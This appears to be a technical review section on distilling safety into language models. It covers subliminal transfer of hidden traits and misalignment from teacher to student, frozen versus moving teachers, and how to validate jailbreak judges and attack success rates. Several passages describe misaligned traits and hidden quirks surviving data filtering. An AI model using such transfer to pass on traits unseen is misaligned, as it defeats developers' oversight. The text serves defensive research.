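The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and Le's team found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher could make students misaligned.

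Their explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for any training text. The teacher's weights have moved from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, so its outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A gradient step on the squared difference, with step size *η*, moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

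$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the text is about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves it towards the teacher in general, including the teacher's preference for cats. If the two models start from different weights, they have different derivatives and the guarantee no longer holds.

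Early results agreed with this, since Cloud and Le's team found no transfer between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found none between Qwen and OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters. After training on numbers generated by a Qwen teacher that favored cats, an OLMo student named cats in 1.7% of its answers, compared with 1.5% before.

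Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained many small students on numbers and counted those that showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student did. The table gives their share of all runs and the typical size of the effect among them.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference |
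|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is possible but usually weak. The counting method also makes transfer easier to find, because a few successful runs are enough. The models tested were mostly base models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours.

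The difference between related and unrelated models was much less clear when the students learned on-policy from the teacher's full next-token distributions. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base model. This is partly because the biased teacher gave bear-related words more probability, even though the text never mentioned bears, and the student learned from those probabilities. When the student learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer. A loss restricted to a short list of safety words, like SafeSteer's, might also block some of this transfer.

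Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA correction and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, it had mentioned them in 8.9%. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained every weight of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

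Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow sets of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice. Students that started from the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the answers to the varied prompts, a filter removed the misaligned ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

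| Training | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the varied prompts, on-policy distillation closed about 79% of the gap between the original model and the teacher, even though the student wrote all the text. On mathematics prompts, it closed only about 23%. In a test on another model, removing misaligned student answers before each update made no real difference. The researchers tuned the learning rate and reported the best run for each method, so a typical run might transfer less. The varied prompts also asked for advice and criticism, where a bad attitude can affect the wording more than it can in a list of numbers.

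Other work suggests that filtering the text isn't enough. In *Mechanist* (2026), a student trained only on the safe-looking answers of an unsafe teacher gave an unsafe answer to a question about laboratory safety. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) removed explicit examples of a teacher's hidden quirk from the training data, but students still confessed to the quirk about as often as before.

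This matters for the choice of teacher because the most convenient teachers start from the same weights as the student. The safest of these is a copy of the student with an added instruction, since its weights contain nothing that the student's don't. But the cat-loving teacher was also just an instructed copy, so an instruction's side effects can spread to unrelated topics. A separately fine-tuned teacher is riskier, because its extra training may have given it traits that no one has looked for. A developer should know what that training contained and test the teacher as thoroughly as a model meant for release.

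Using a teacher from another model family probably reduces the risk of passing on bad behaviour, but doesn't remove it. It probably also makes safety harder to transfer, because good behaviour passes from teacher to student in the same way. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students' rate of misalignment fell almost to its original level.

To find a hidden trait, the developer can train a control student in the same way from a teacher without the suspect training, then look for differences in how the two students answer unrelated questions. Nief and colleagues' results are a reason to run this test with the system prompt used in training as well as with others.

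### Frozen and moving teachers

The strongest safety evidence for freezing the teacher comes from *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in less common languages. In the paper's method, the student gets a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also includes the English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.

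The main version keeps the teacher frozen. Qin and colleagues also tried moving it towards the student after each update, using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

The student's weights replace half of the original teacher in 69 updates when *α* is 1%, and in 14 when it is 5%. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF contain harmful requests in ten languages, and MMMLU and MGSM test knowledge and mathematics in several languages.

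| Teacher | ASR, MultiJail | ASR, PKU-SafeRLHF | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 22.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Frozen | 10.0% | 7.6% | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| *α* = 1% | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| *α* = 2% | 14.7% | 6.7% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| *α* = 5% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 58.5% | 69.2% |

When the teacher was updated at the 5% rate, training did more harm than good. The evidence against slower updates is weaker, because at 1% and 2% the student did slightly better on one of the two safety tests than the student trained with a frozen teacher. The comparison covers only one model, and its attack success rates count unintelligible replies as successes, so some of the successful attacks at 5% may have produced gibberish rather than harmful advice.

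Qin and colleagues suggest that the updates damaged the teacher's safeguards in English, which it was supposed to teach. A toy calculation shows how such damage can build up. Suppose a single number describes some feature of the model's answers, and the teacher's extra instructions raise it by 1. At each update, the student moves 10% of the way toward the instructed teacher. With a frozen teacher, the student rises by 1 and stops. If the teacher also moves 1% of the way toward the student at each update, the student has risen by about 1.7 after 100 updates. If the teacher moves 5% of the way, the student has risen by about 3.8 and is still rising.

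The instructions keep adding their effect to a model that already shows it. This is useful if the effect is better reasoning, but side effects such as excess caution or garbled language accumulate in the same way. Random errors can feed back too. The training loss is little help in detecting these problems because it measures only the distance between two models that are changing together.

Qin and colleagues cite two papers that favour slow updates. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a slowly moving teacher gave better final results than a frozen one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses a moving average, or else limits how far the teacher's probabilities may move from the initial model's. That limit ties the teacher to the original model permanently, while under a plain moving average the original model's influence eventually fades.

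More recent work on other tasks mostly supports updating the teacher at least a little. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), every method of updating the teacher beat keeping it frozen on Qwen3-8B. *PE-OPSD* (2026), which trains image generators, found that a frozen teacher worked about as well as an updated one early in training but led to a lower final score. An update rate of 0.1% worked best, and 10% badly degraded the images.

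*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when updating works. In mathematics training, the best update rate was 1% and the worst was 5%, while for tool use a frozen teacher was best. The researchers then replaced the continuous updates with a 40% jump every ten steps, keeping the teacher frozen between jumps. Each jump moves the teacher about as far as ten updates of 5%. The average score over five tests was 65.3% with the continuous updates, 71.8% with the jumps and 71.9% with a frozen teacher. Copying the student completely every ten steps gave 72.9%.

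Fast updating therefore caused damage in that experiment mainly by changing the targets at every step. A frozen teacher didn't fully protect the model either. The model's tool-use score fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% after it had trained on four subjects in turn.

The safety and reasoning results probably disagree because the two kinds of training have different goals. Reasoning training is meant to make the student better than the original model, and the teacher often has a correct solution or an error message to guide it. The multilingual method is meant to spread safeguards that the original model already has, so updating the teacher to follow the student adds little and could weaken those safeguards. Most refusal training resembles the multilingual case, so a frozen teacher is the sensible default for a short run.

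### Averaging, retraining or replacing the teacher

Averaging the student's weights into the teacher's adds no new information about what is harmful. It can adapt the teacher to the student's current text, but it can't correct the teacher's failure to recognize some harms or introduce a new policy. It also works only when the two models have the same architecture, so a Llama student can't be averaged with a BERT classifier or a teacher like SafeLM.

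Averaging fits a long run in which the student is learning other skills and a frozen copy no longer gives useful guidance. Periodic updates are safer than continuous ones because the developer can test each new teacher on harmful and harmless prompts before using it, and go back to the previous teacher if the new one does worse.

Retraining the teacher on fresh labels is better when it is generally good but makes mistakes that people can identify, such as missing a new type of fraud or applying an outdated rule about security research. The examples should include recent requests and answers from the current student. As with a retrained judge, people or an unrelated supervisor should provide the labels. COPSD shows that retraining can also correct excess caution, but that a few too many training passes can ruin the teacher, so the developer should repeat the original checks as well as test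 the new cases.

If the teacher lacks the ability to recognise a danger, more labels may not help, and the developer should replace it. The developer should also replace a teacher that may have a hidden trait, since no one can write labels to correct a trait they haven't identified. Replacing the teacher doesn't remove what the student has already learned from it. The developer can restart the student from a checkpoint saved before it was trained with the old teacher, or train it further with the new one and test whether the trait is gone.

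## Testing whether the safety carried over

The target model's safety score from the supervisor may improve only because the model has learned what the supervisor scores as safe, so the developer needs separate tests. The developer first chooses a judge, because the safety figures in all the later tests depend on it.

### A judge unrelated to the supervisor

If the judge shares the supervisor's blind spots, it scores the mistakes that the target model copied as successes. PreSafe's evaluation has this weakness because DeepSeek-V3 was one of the safe models whose refusals trained the BERT classifier, and a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2, was the main judge. If both classify a dangerous request as acceptable, the classifier trains the target model to answer it and the judge passes the answer.

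In an appendix, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead. The table gives the attack success rate of three untrained DeepSeek models under each judge.

| Untrained model | WildJailbreak, DeepSeek-V3.2 | WildJailbreak, GPT-4o-mini | StrongReject, DeepSeek-V3.2 | StrongReject, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64.4% | 79.6% | 66.0% | 70.9% |
| 8B | 59.2% | 71.1% | 52.9% | 32.3% |
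| 14B | 54.0% | 66.8% | 50.6% | 53.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's figures are 12 to 15 points higher than the other judge's on WildJailbreak, but on StrongReject they range from 5 points higher to 21 points lower, so no fixed correction would convert one judge's results into the other's.

The prompt changed along with the judge. Under its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 checks whether the answer gives specific harmful content. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini, as printed, contradicts itself, because one part requires "yes" for an unsafe answer and another requires "Yes" for a refusal. A clean comparison would use the same saved answers and the same instructions for both judges.

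PreSafe's improvement is large under both judges. After training, the 7B model's rate on WildJailbreak was 18.8% under DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24.4% under GPT-4o-mini, although the second figure is for a version that learned from its own reasoning-off mode. The model almost certainly became safer, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2 after comparing four candidates on three models' answers to StrongReject. They had no human labels, so they treated the candidates' majority verdict as correct. In a two-two tie, they treated each candidate's verdict as correct in turn.

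| Candidate judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.7% | 97.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.8% | 76.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.1% | 85.3% | 96.7% |

Under this reference standard, a judge scores higher when it agrees with the other candidates. The recall and precision figures imply that GPT-4o-mini flagged the most answers and Gemini the fewest, with DeepSeek and Qwen in between. A moderately strict judge will usually be in the majority whether or not the majority is right, so DeepSeek and Qwen would probably have scored highest regardless of their accuracy. If three candidates make the same error, it also counts as correct, and the one judge that avoids it is marked wrong.

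Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to score their own families' answers higher, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models rank their own medical answers higher than other judges do. The evidence from safety tests is weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of favouritism. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests mental-health counselling, a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's answers and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's, so the judges did not seem to favour either family.

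Any bias the judge has towards the target model's family would affect the target's scores both before and after training, so much of it should cancel out in the comparison. A standard of harm shared by the judge and the supervisor doesn't cancel out, because training moves the target model towards that standard. It's therefore more important for the judge to be unrelated to the supervisor than to the target model.

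### What counts as a successful attack

Chen and colleagues intend to count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, but their main judge's prompt also counts vague or irrelevant answers as safe. They then report all the answers it marked safe as refusals. For example, the 7B model's attack success rate of 5.4% on StrongReject becomes a refusal rate of 94.6%.

The two definitions can give very different results. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. According to the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the target model failed to refuse 52.0% of the requests but complied with only 16.9%.

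Counting every non-refusal as harmful overstates the danger when a model gives safe advice or rambles. It can also make training look more effective than it was. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests, evades 50 and answers 20 harmfully. After training, it refuses 75, evades 5 and still answers 20 harmfully. The non-refusal rate has fallen from 70% to 25% with no reduction in harm.

Graders agree more on the cruder measure, the non-refusal rate. Across Bin Safi's eight graders, it ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, while the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Bin Safi recommends reporting both rates, along with the number of answers given each label.

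### How well judges agree with people

The best automated judges agree fairly well with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods on two datasets. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its judgments matched the human labels for 92.3% of 400 answers in one dataset and 95.2% of 330 in the other.

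The JailbreakBench method, whose prompt Chen and colleagues used for their main results, was weaker. People had labelled 73 of the 330 answers as successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged about 85, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. The measured rate of 26% is close to the true rate of 22% only because the two kinds of error partly cancel. They may not cancel in the same way after training. (Mu ran the method on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 might do better.)

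Small general-purpose models can be much worse judges than dedicated classifiers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. HarmBench's dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, while three prompted models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters caught 6% to 65%. Overall agreement can hide such failures. On a different set of 900 answers, Bin Safi found that Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time, although it labelled none of the answers as compliant. Agreement was that high because most of the answers were refusals.

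*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is far more pessimistic. It compared established judges with human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack, and found that the judges did little better than chance. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which is another reason to distrust a reference standard made from votes. But the sample contained only answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals that make judges look accurate in other tests, so the result applies to hard cases rather than a typical test.

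A change in style can also look like a change in safety. *Know Thy Judge* reports that changing only the style of answers can raise the share of harmful answers a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. Safety training changes style too, so people should label a sample of answers from both the original and trained models.

Those labels also allow a correction. If the judge catches a share *r* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

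$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's classifier flags about 97% of harmful answers (*r*) and 16% of harmless ones (*f*). If training lowered a model's true rate of harmful answers from 50% to 5%, the measured rate would fall from 57% to 20%. Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the classifier's precision. But precision falls as harmful answers become rarer, so using the pre-training precision of 86% would give a corrected rate of 17% after training instead of 5%. On plain refusals, which are easy to classify, *f* would probably be lower.

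### How precise the measured rate is

PreSafe's 18.8% on WildJailbreak is 47 failures on 250 prompts. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* prompts, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.188 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.188 \times 0.812}{250}} \approx 0.188 \pm 0.048$$

The true rate on prompts like these could therefore plausibly be from 14% to 24%. Halving the width of this range would take 1,000 prompts.

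That is precise enough to separate PreSafe from SafePath, a rival method that scored 32.8% on the same benchmark, with an interval of about 27% to 39%, but not precise enough for many smaller comparisons. On StrongReject, the 14B model scored 4.8% with PreSafe and 5.8% with R2D, a difference of three prompts out of 313. A perfect score is also uncertain, since a model with no failures on 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

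The interval accounts only for which prompts happened to be in the test. It leaves out judge errors and variation between training runs, and changing the judge and prompt moved the untrained model's score by 15 points. Many researchers don't report an interval at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

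### Attacks and harms absent from training

A model can pass tests on familiar attacks by memorising patterns, without learning general judgement. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to write training requests disguised as role play, fiction and educational questions, so a new role-play prompt is only a mild test of PreSafe. A stronger test is to retrain the model without one category of harm, such as fraud, and one type of disguise. If it then refuses requests for help with fraud almost as often as a model trained on fraud examples, it has learned something general.

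The test should also include other languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes answers from a Llama-3-8B chat model to harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-4o judged 9 of 314 English answers unsafe, compared with 129 of 311 in Swahili. Another 94 Swahili answers were invalid, so counting them as safe would have made the model look safer than it was.

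### Harmless requests and general ability

A model may be safe only because it refuses too much. To check for this, the developer should measure how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as those in XSTest, and how often it refuses ordinary ones. The developer should report these two rates separately from the results on harmful requests. Chen and colleagues combine refusals of harmful and harmless requests in one F1 score, which is 88.9% for the 7B model even though it refused 57 of 500 everyday requests.

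Ability tests are also needed, because a damaged model can look safe when its answers are too poor to be harmful. The tests should be larger than a 30-problem mathematics competition and cover the skills users need. It's best to compare the scores with those of a model trained on the same data without the supervisor, so that gains from ordinary fine-tuning don't hide a loss of ability caused by the supervisor.

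### Other settings and later training

Good results in one prompt format may not hold in another, as the ROPD repairs showed. The developer should test every format available to users, including those with a system prompt or a long conversation.

Sampling once per request can also hide risk. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time. The first always fails on the same 10% of requests, and the second has a 10% chance of failing on any request. After ten attempts at each request, the first model has failed on 10% of them, but the second has failed at least once on about 65%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when they varied temperature. The average attack success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became much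 more varied. They argue that rates from one attempt and from many attempts measure different things and shouldn't be compared.

Repeated sampling also increases the effect of judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, sampling 100 answers per request will produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. People should therefore check the flagged answers in these tests.

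Finally, the developer should fine-tune the finished model on an ordinary task and repeat the safety tests. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, all the student models looked safe until they were trained on school mathematics. Without this test, the developer could release a model that becomes unsafe when a customer fine-tunes it.

### Controls that show what the supervisor contributed

These tests can show that the model became safer, but not why. To find the cause, the developer needs further training runs that each change one part of the method.

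| Control | If it works as well as the full method | If it works much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, no supervisor signal | Ordinary fine-tuning produced the safety | The signal or its extra loss made a difference |
| Supervisor's labels shuffled among the requests | The extra loss helps whatever the labels are | The correct verdicts matter |
| Fine-tuning directly on the teacher's answers | The teacher's text is enough | The method transfers something that this fine-tuning doesn't |
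| A different teacher | The result doesn't depend on one teacher | The choice of teacher matters |

As the first control, Chen and colleagues trained without the head, and the model refused far fewer disguised requests. They didn't report a run with shuffled labels, so the head might help for reasons unrelated to BERT's verdicts. Shuffling labels across all the requests would remove the link between a request and its label. Shuffling them separately within the harmful and harmless groups would mostly keep the yes-or-no distinction but remove BERT's finer judgement. If PreSafe worked as well with this second set of labels as with the originals, plain yes-or-no labels would probably be enough.

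Their direct distillation run used token probabilities, so it doesn't quite match the third control. They also tried different teachers, but they graded the main results with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the self-taught models with GPT-4o-mini, which makes it hard to separate the teacher's effect from the judge's. Changing the teacher is most informative when the new one is about as capable as the first but less safe. If the student becomes just as safe, its safety probably didn't come from the teacher.

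Each control should have at least three runs with different random seeds. In the Jev experiments, two runs with the same reward differed by 11 percentage points in attack success. With only one run per method, a developer could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the supervisor.

### Acceptance checklist

Before testing, the developer should set limits for harmful answers, over-refusal and loss of ability. The model passes if:

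- Two judges unrelated to the supervisor both find a clear improvement, and human labels on at least 200 answers from each of the original and trained models support it.
- The upper end of the 95% interval for harmful answers is below the limit, with refusals and evasions counted separately.
- No held-out attack, harm category or language exceeds the limit by itself.
- Refusals of harmless requests and losses on ability tests stay within their limits.
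- The safety results hold across prompt templates, temperatures and repeated attempts.
- After ordinary fine-tuning, the model is still safer than one trained without the supervisor.
- Over at least three runs, the full method beats both the run without the signal and the run with shuffled labels.
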